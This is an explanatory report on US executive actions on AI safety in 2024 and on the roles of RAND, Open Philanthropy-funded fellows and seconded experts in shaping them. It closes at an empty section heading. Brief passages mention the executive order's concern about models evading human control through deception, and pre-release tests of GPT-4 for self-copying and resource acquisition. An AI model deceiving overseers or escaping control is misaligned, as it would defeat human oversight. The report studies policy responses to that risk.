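# US federal AI safety measures taken by executive action in 2024, and the part played by quiet advocacy and expert advice

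## Executive power over AI and the October 2023 order

In 2024 President Joe Biden's administration took three steps on the safety of advanced AI without a new act of Congress. In August the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, signed agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly to the government. In October Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with instructions for military, intelligence and civilian agencies. All three steps built on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

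Researchers, foundations and AI companies advised officials throughout this period, often in private. How much their advice shaped the measures depends partly on the legal powers officials had and partly on what Biden had already told them to do in 2023.

### Orders, rules, memoranda and agreements

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction for members of Congress. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of an order about notices on union membership. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's revocation,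 and Barack Obama reversed that in 2009. Congress can prevent this by writing an order's terms into a statute, but it did not do so for Executive Order 14110.

An official typically writes the first draft of an executive order, and the White House budget office circulates it to interested agencies. The agencies argue over the wording through three or more rounds before Justice Department lawyers check it. Presidents seldom take part at this stage. The public has no right to see or comment on the draft, so an outsider who wants to change a sentence has to reach the people writing it.

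An agency rule takes longer to make than an order or guidance and is harder to remove, and it can bind private companies directly. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and publishes a final rule. Rules under the Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, follow a special version of this procedure. The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* (2016) exempts them from the general statute on rulemaking but normally requires at least 30 days for comment. It also requires the agency to answer the comments in writing when it publishes the final rule. A new president can withdraw orders and guidance at once, but repealing a finished rule takes time and has its own required steps, according to Congress's research service, which FAS quoted in *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. A proposed rule lacks this protection, and nobody has to obey it until the agency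 finalises it.

National security memoranda are the least visible of the formal instruments. They are presidential directives that generally grow out of the policy papers of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. They have the same legal effect as executive orders, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, and many never become public. In *Overlooked Orders*, Galvin (2024) reviewed the available directives and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy. A memorandum gives orders to agencies and affects companies only indirectly, for instance by deciding which agency will test their products. A later president can rescind it as easily as an executive order.

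The government needs no special legal power to make a voluntary agreement with companies, but it also has little to enforce. The Biden administration took this approach before the order, and on 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models for security risks before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief would need to copy it). Eight more companies signed up that September. No statute required any of them to keep these promises. By November 2023 the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, expected attention to turn to whether a president could compel disclosures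 that many leading developers had so far agreed to make voluntarily.

### The Defense Production Act's information power

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the best performance of their time. A later Senate bill cites testimony from September 2023 that the government might lack the authority to deal with the extreme security risks such models could pose. Officials who wanted mandatory reporting therefore had to find the power in an existing statute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published in July 2024 by the legal research group LawAI, reviewed the candidate statutes and put the Defense Production Act first. It concluded that a full system for licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

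The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, during the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes it as a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defence. GAO, Congress's audit office, summarises the three parts that remain active. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and allocate materials. Title III covers purchases and loans to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to assess the industrial base. Biden used only Title VII for the October 2023 order.

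The key provision is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before using the power, an official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks the government to keep information confidential, the government must do so unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term presumably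 matters more to executives of a large AI developer, since the company could easily afford the fine.

BIS, the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, including those on advanced chips for China, exercises this power for the president. It also surveys industries that matter to defence. A 2012 order delegated the president's authority to the department, which delegated it to BIS, as the bureau explained in the Federal Register (2024). BIS had surveyed the AI sector before, most recently in 1994, according to LawAI.

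Critics attacked the use of the act almost from the start. In March 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House oversight committee was divided over whether it was an illegal abuse of power, and a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history. Biden's reporting requirement restricted nothing, since a company that found alarming abilities in its model would have met its duty by reporting them. The common complaint that the act concerns production and gives no power to restrict it therefore did not apply to the requirement.

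LawAI thought the published objections were weak but raised a better one. BIS surveys had always covered an industry at a single moment, while Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". LawAI also noted that the first President Bush had said in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on business owners. BIS argued that arms makers and cybersecurity firms would build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and well guarded. This is a good justification for asking about cybersecurity and reliability. It is less convincing for tests of whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a biological weapon, which BIS justified as preparing the defence industry for what enemies might do with the models. Nobody had sued by July 2024.

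Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was modest compared with what the Pentagon later threatened. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, probably under Title I, to obtain its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, called that an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that any part of the act lets a president force a company to hand over a model for vetting. If they are right, the act could support a reporting rule but not compulsory government testing, so AISI needed the companies' consent to test their models.

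The act also expires unless Congress renews it. It was set to run until September 2026 when Rozenshtein wrote. The month after Rozenshtein's piece, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* that the Trump administration was still turning to the act, this time for fuel production. Under the act's terms, section 705 would remain in force for two years after the rest expired.

### What Biden ordered in October 2023

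Executive Order 14110 covers immigration, civil rights, privacy, competition and much else. The 2024 measures originate in a few pages of its fourth section (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

Section 4.1 covered guidance and testing, and assigned most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and it writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. Biden gave it 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities (above all in cybersecurity and biology), and tell developers how to run red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for judging whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, chemical or biological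 threats.

Section 4.1 of the order did not create a new institute or give officials the right to examine a company's unreleased model. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. It had no power to regulate. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST.

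Section 4.2 contained the compulsory part. Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The companies had to report on:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results.

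Until NIST issued its guidance, the last item covered the results of any tests "that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report under it.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model by several conditions, all of which a model has to meet:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
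- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learned by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

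The order gives three examples of the last condition: making it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. The third has long worried AI safety researchers, and its inclusion in a 2023 presidential order is striking. The definition also closes an obvious loophole by covering models whose developers have added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

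Nobody can apply this definition before training a model, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. So the order also set provisional thresholds that a company could calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, reporting applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if the machines stood in one data centre on a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

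In section 4.8, Biden told the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee the drafting of the memorandum and to submit a text within 270 days. The memorandum was to guide military and intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with safeguards for people's rights and safety, and to direct action against hostile uses of AI by foreign powers. Neither instruction mentioned government tests of commercial models, though the general task of addressing AI's national security risks was broad enough to include them.

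Trump's revocation removed all these instructions. It did not by itself undo what agencies had already done, but three days later Trump ordered a review of every action taken under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation also did not affect BIS's power under section 705, which came from the 2012 order. A later administration could therefore ask AI companies for similar reports without going to Congress, provided the act was still in force.

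### Quiet advocacy and expert advice

Quiet advocacy means trying to shape policy without a public campaign, through private briefings, help with drafting, and the funding or placing of experts. Expert advice is technical information or judgement that officials use to make a decision, such as an estimate of how much computing power the next generation of models will need. Unlike an advocate, who wants a particular outcome, an adviser at least in principle answers the official's question and leaves the decision to the official.

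One person can give advice and advocate in the same meeting. An engineer who explains how to measure training compute is giving advice, but if the engineer's employer hopes for a reporting law, the explanation may also serve as advocacy. Officials often take ordinary technical advice in private, so secrecy does not distinguish the two. It is more useful to know who raised the idea, who paid for the expert's time, and whether officials did something they would not otherwise have done. The last is the hardest to establish, and a record of a meeting or a grant is not enough to settle it. For example, the research organisation RAND helped draft the reporting requirement in section 4.2, but that alone does not show whether RAND supplied the aim or only the wording.

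### Timeline, October 2023 to January 2025

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The administration announces AISI.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it believes are developing dual-use foundation models, two days before the 90-day deadline.
- **26 July 2024:** The 270-day deadline arrives for NIST's guidelines and for the draft memorandum.
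- **29 August 2024:** AISI announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes its proposed reporting rule and allows 30 days for comment.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs NSM-25.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, as a note in the U.S. Code records.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump orders the review of actions taken under it.

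## RAND's part in drafting the 2023 reporting requirement

RAND, which helped draft section 4.2 of the 2023 order, is a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. It has nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $350 million, according to Schneider's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, led technology and national security policy in Biden's White House before joining RAND in 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, worked with him at the White House and moved to RAND the same year. BIS based its 2024 rule on the reporting requirement, so RAND's work on the order is the best-documented case of outside experts contributing to the 2024 measures.

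### What Politico reported

In December 2023 Politico published an account of RAND's role, based partly on a recording of an internal meeting that October. Matheny had told staff that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, a remark later quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

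Politico's other main finding was that RAND staff, including Alstott, its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this finding in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024.

RAND did not deny helping. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Cruz wrote that a spokesperson also described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought this played down RAND's role, but it is a substantial admission, because whoever makes the initial recommendation may have supplied the idea. An AI researcher made this point to Politico,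 in remarks quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, saying that RAND had gone beyond helping officials write up their own priorities and become an "influence operation".

RAND's later account had a different emphasis. In September 2025, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise "in response to requests from policymakers" (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*). These accounts could all be true, for example, if an official asked RAND what the government should know about large training runs and RAND replied with a draft reporting requirement.

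Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The amounts in the foundation's own grant descriptions add up to $16 million, the figure Cruz used. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research useful to policymakers. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes another $10.5 million in October for similar work, for RAND's graduate school and for a centre for China studies. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have, though its description does not mention work on the order.

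Sixteen million dollars is less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue, but that share understates its importance. Most of RAND's work answers questions set by a paying sponsor, whereas unconstrained money lets researchers develop a policy idea before any official has asked for one. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as in its early years, and he credited foundations for part of it. Open Philanthropy gave a further $16 million for RAND's technology work by May 2025, and separately gave $14 million for biosecurity.

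### Alstott's testimony and the signed order

On 19 September 2023, nearly six weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), the written testimony, contains them in full. The table compares them with the text of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). The first three rows cover the three parts of Alstott's first recommendation, on computing clusters.

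| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Owners report the existence, location and computing power of clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second | Adopted, with a different threshold |
| Large clusters have adequate cybersecurity | Set no security requirement for cluster owners | Left out |
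| Clusters have identity checks for anyone running a very large computation | Told Commerce to propose rules making cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, and making foreign resellers check identities | Weakened: foreign customers only |
| Developers of frontier models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations, protect them from theft and leaks | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report what protections they have | Weakened: a duty to report, with no minimum standard |
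| Independent assessors review frontier models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Left out |
| Companies and government share safety problems within a safe harbour | Created no such arrangement in its AI safety section | Left out |
| Gene synthesis companies and device makers verify their customers | Told the White House science office to write a screening framework that includes customer checks, and made buying from suppliers that follow it a condition of federal life-science funding | Weakened: a funding condition |
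| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Put sequence screening in the same framework, without setting a length | Weakened: a funding condition |

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations. His evidence was a footnote telling the reader to compare the hearing with the order, but that comparison does not support his claim. Only the reporting of clusters appears in the order more or less as Alstott proposed it. The order addresses the subjects of four of the six recommendations, or five if one generously treats a company's report on its red-team tests as a form of independent review, but it does not include the safe harbour.

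Even the cluster requirement was narrower than Alstott's example. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format then usual for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold. A cluster of 10,000 could in theory train a model with more than 10^26 operations in just under four months, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster.

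The missing review matters most, because Cruz described the order as a plan "for the government to control AI development". Alstott had proposed something much closer to control than the order's reporting requirement, which gave no official the power to block a model. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he compared the review to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of rocket launches and told the senators that government could give a model "a green light or a red light".

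The White House did not necessarily reject RAND's advice. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new powers, while Biden's drafters had only the power to gather information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Alstott told the senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI that would predictably kill millions of people, and he suggested several bodies that could be given that authority, including BIS. Biden did order a study of something similar, telling the Homeland Security Secretary to recommend ways, including compulsory safety evaluations, to regulate models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

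The order also contains much that Alstott's testimony does not, such as the separate threshold for biological models and the list of red-team results to be reported. RAND's drafts may have included these details, or officials may have added them; the testimony contains no evidence either way.

### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

In July 2023, ten weeks before Alstott testified, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave the 10^26 figure as an example of a simple test for deciding which models to regulate. Under this test, regulators would assume that any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have dangerous capabilities. Several of the paper's authors worked at AI companies, including OpenAI.

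Anderljung and colleagues also saw problems with a fixed threshold. They suggested that it might fall over time by a formula, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. They also worried that a company could openly release a model trained just below the threshold and that someone else could then train it past the threshold. To address this, they suggested that some minimal requirements might apply to the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

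Others publicly advocated the broader idea of regulating AI through computing power. The research group GovAI responded to an open request for information from the White House science office with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which said that regulators needed more visibility into frontier development and that computing power was a particularly promising place to intervene. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, by Luke Muehlhauser, proposed tracking advanced chips and requiring a licence to assemble large numbers of them. Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended both of its 2023 technology gifts to RAND.

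Two people could also have arrived at 10^26 independently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The next power of ten is 10^26, five times as much. Anyone who wanted a round number a little above what existing models had used would probably have picked it, and Alstott described his threshold as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

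Setting the threshold above existing models was more of a choice than the exact figure was. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested starting at the level of models already in use, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The European Union later chose 10^25 operations for its AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) classes 10^25 to 10^26 operations as the frontier of that time and places the American threshold above it, so the threshold left out models already on the market and applied to the next generation. BIS kept the figure in its proposed rule.

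### What matching text can prove

A line-by-line match between the testimony and the order would very likely have meant that they had a common source, but it would not have shown who influenced whom. RAND published the testimony, so a White House drafter could have copied it without speaking to RAND. Alstott and the drafters could both have taken the threshold from Anderljung and colleagues. Or Alstott could have presented to the Senate ideas from a draft order that he had already worked on.

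The last possibility deserves more attention than Cruz gave it. An order this long was presumably well advanced by 19 September, given the usual rounds of agency review. Alstott had also served as a director at the National Security Council and an assistant director at the White House science office. He and the officials who later wrote the order may have worked out some of these ideas together while he was in government. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the ideas came from RAND or from the White House.

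A shared detail is better evidence when it is arbitrary. Coincidence would be hard to believe if both texts had set the gene screening threshold at 50 base pairs or the cluster threshold at 10,000 chips, but neither number is in the order. The one striking number the texts share is 10^26, which was already in print and which people could easily have chosen independently.

Politico's reporting and RAND's own concessions make it very likely that RAND staff supplied text for section 4, but they don't establish whether Biden would have required reports without them. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND research centre, told VentureBeat that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already part of the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Nevo was defending an employer, but the dates support the point, since the first companies made those commitments, which also covered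 testing, in July 2023. Officials therefore already had much of the content of the reporting requirement. RAND could still have proposed turning the promises into a legal duty and supplied the threshold that determined who had to report.

### Cruz's charge and RAND's defence

Cruz also argued that RAND had close ties to AI companies that stood to benefit from the executive order, and several of the ties were real. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose and remove some of the company's directors. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI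 policy* (2026).

The charge can hold even if no one acted in bad faith. Because of the leading developers' voluntary commitments, reporting would add little burden for them, and it might reassure customers and Congress. A newcomer would have to build testing and security systems from scratch. People with ties to the established companies supplied text for the rule, and the newcomer could neither see nor join the drafting. Cruz made a similar accusation about outside-funded experts working inside agencies, saying that AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to hold back competition.

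Cruz overstated some of this. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it was not. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term as a trustee would end in December 2023, so Cruz was probably wrong to call him a current trustee nine months later. Much of the letter accuses the administration of planning to censor speech, which has little to do with reports on training runs and model weights.

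The threshold counts more heavily against the charge. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and a few developers with similar resources would train models using more than 10^26 operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that no start-up, academic group or open-source group can raise the money for frontier training, so rules at that level fall on the largest technology companies and their partners. A company hoping to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted a lower threshold. A fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, but Biden told the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly.

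The evidence of influence is stronger for the foundation than for the companies. Politico described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises preventing an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy has been one of the movement's main funders, and Muehlhauser had publicly favoured tighter control of large clusters than Alstott proposed. But the Washington Examiner, which has been critical of these networks, pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. The grants probably paid for more of this advice without changing its content.

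In RAND's defence, Nevo told VentureBeat that it had given policymakers research and analysis for decades: "It is literally what we do." This is a fair answer to the suggestion that helping with a draft was improper, but it is less convincing on who set the direction. Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, but also that RAND persuades the sponsor to frame the question differently about a third of the time. Officials may well have asked for help, as RAND says, and still come away with a different idea of what they needed.

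Officials who relied on RAND alone would also have missed a disagreement among experts. Alstott's written testimony stated flatly that existing AI models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked him about the danger, he replied that RAND had not finished its experiment and was still working out how large the danger was. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same hearing that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low and that other measures, such as DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority. That December, the House science committee complained to NIST about AI safety research that made claims without evidence, and linked to a RAND report on biological attacks as an example,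 according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023).

Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and name everyone there who had advised the government on the order. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Dated copies of RAND's drafts, with the requests that prompted them, would show whether the White House asked for a reporting requirement or RAND proposed one.

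## Outside-funded experts in government posts

RAND's staff helped with the 2023 order from outside the government. Other people with ties to AI safety organisations took government posts, and in some cases a university or nonprofit kept paying them while they served. Some came on secondment under a 1970 statute or through fellowships that train technical people for policy work, while others were ordinary appointees.

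### Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal staff. Within about five years, federal agencies were instead using it to borrow people from outside, as Cui, Ho and colleagues explain in *Governing by Assignment* (2024).

A secondment begins when an agency needs someone. The candidate must have spent at least 90 days in a career post with an eligible employer: a university, a state, local or tribal government, a federally funded research centre, or a nonprofit that an agency has certified. Companies do not qualify, so OpenAI could not lend an engineer to the Commerce Department this way. The agency, the employer and the candidate sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. They do not need approval from the federal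 personnel office (OPM), according to its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

The secondee almost always remains employed and paid by the outside organisation. The agency can reimburse all, some or none of the salary. OPM tells the two sides to split the cost according to who benefits more. Read literally, this guidance makes it odd for a nonprofit to cover a whole salary unless it expects most of the benefit, but OPM allows exceptions when money is short.

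The agreement specifies who supervises the secondee. In practice, secondees do the agency's work under the agency's officials. They can lead a project and assign tasks, but OPM says they cannot rate, reward or discipline federal employees. The agency or the employer can end the arrangement at any time, and it ends automatically if the secondee leaves the employer. The employer therefore keeps some power over the secondee even if it never gives an instruction.

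Nobody knows how many secondees the federal government has. Agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM since 1997, and GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found that OPM could not say how often agencies used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. GAO recommended that OPM collect proper data, but OPM disagreed. Secondees made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the four agencies GAO examined, while they filled nearly one in eight posts at the National Science Foundation. The four agencies mostly chose people through existing professional relationships and did not advertise.

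### Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and briefly worked as a contractor at OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot described meeting people at CSET who knew the technology well but could not get policy jobs because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy incubated the institute and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

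Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds a full-time placement for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, far less than an AI company would pay. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in the first class of Horizon fellows. Ten went to think tanks, two to Congress and three to the executive branch. Those three joined the Defense Department, the health department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and only the one at the cybersecurity agency worked on AI. None went to the White House or the Commerce Department, though both had taken fellows by the time *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* was published. A job advertisement from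 the Horizon Institute for Public Service in early 2026 put the total at more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 to come that year.

More than 90% of former Horizon fellows moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Lisa Einstein, the AI fellow at the cybersecurity agency, became its first chief AI officer in August 2024. Horizon exists largely to help people start new careers, which fits poorly with the rules on secondment. OPM tells agencies not to offer secondees permanent jobs and says the programme is not for changing careers.

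### Ben Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the White House

The best-documented secondment is Ben Buchanan's. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner reported on the secondment in April 2026, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 before running RAND, used the 1970 act to bring in Buchanan to help with AI policy. Matheny had been CSET's founding director.

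CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner linked this funding to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested around the time CSET's staff arrived in the White House.

The way Buchanan was paid weakens this argument. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits during the White House job, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of every month. Open Philanthropy's support came earlier and was less direct. It funded a research centre where Buchanan could work on AI and national security and where Matheny could get to know that work. That probably mattered more to Buchanan's appointment than who paid the salary, but any foundation that funds a university centre provides the same kind of support.

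The Washington Examiner counted restrictions on selling advanced chips to China among Buchanan's main achievements and noted that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep chip controls. The order of events does not suggest that Buchanan was acting for Anthropic. The first of these controls dates from October 2022, well over two years before the letter, and Buchanan had argued in 2020, before Anthropic existed, that governments should treat computing power as a tool of national security policy.

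Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. Nothing in the published account contradicts him. He later became Biden's special adviser on AI and worked on NSM-25, so he was the outside-funded expert most likely to have had the seniority to change the 2024 measures.

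### The first leaders of the AI Safety Institute

In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser in Biden's White House, as director of AISI. Kelly had worked on the domestic parts of the 2023 order, including those on competition, privacy and workers. Her appointment therefore owed more to the administration's own staff than to any foundation's programme.

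Paul Christiano's appointment was more contentious. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received grants from Open Philanthropy. Its staff tested GPT-4 before release for signs that it could copy itself and acquire resources. AISI needed someone with experience in that kind of work, which very few people had.

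In March 2024, VentureBeat reported from anonymous sources that NIST staff were in revolt over Christiano's expected appointment and that some had threatened to resign. They objected to the speed of the hiring and to his links with effective altruism, which they feared would damage the institute's objectivity. A week later, the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated the story in much more hostile terms and blamed Raimondo for rushing the appointment. In April, Raimondo announced that Christiano would be AISI's head of AI safety, in charge of designing and running tests of frontier models.

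The Daily Beast wrongly reported that Christiano saw the odds of AI eradicating humanity as a coin flip. He had spoken of a 50% chance of "doom", but in an April 2023 post he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die in that period. These numbers are still alarming, and a NIST scientist might reasonably have wondered how anyone arrived at them.

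The staff's complaint about process is harder to dismiss, because NIST's reputation depends on companies and other governments trusting its measurements. The complaint is also evidence against the idea that outsiders had captured the agency. If the reports are right, a cabinet secretary wanted Christiano over the objections of the agency's own scientists. Raimondo made the decision, regardless of who first suggested him.

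Critics paid less attention to Christiano's more recent tie to Anthropic. He had been one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside Matheny, and stepped down in April 2024 to join AISI. Four months later AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic. The trustees had no financial stake in the company, but Christiano had helped to oversee a developer whose models his new employer would test. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving AISI. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) criticizes such moves, arguing that AI companies use the revolving door to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

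By late 2026, concern about the institute's independence centered on the White House. The institute's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration had also renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

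### The conflict-of-interest charge

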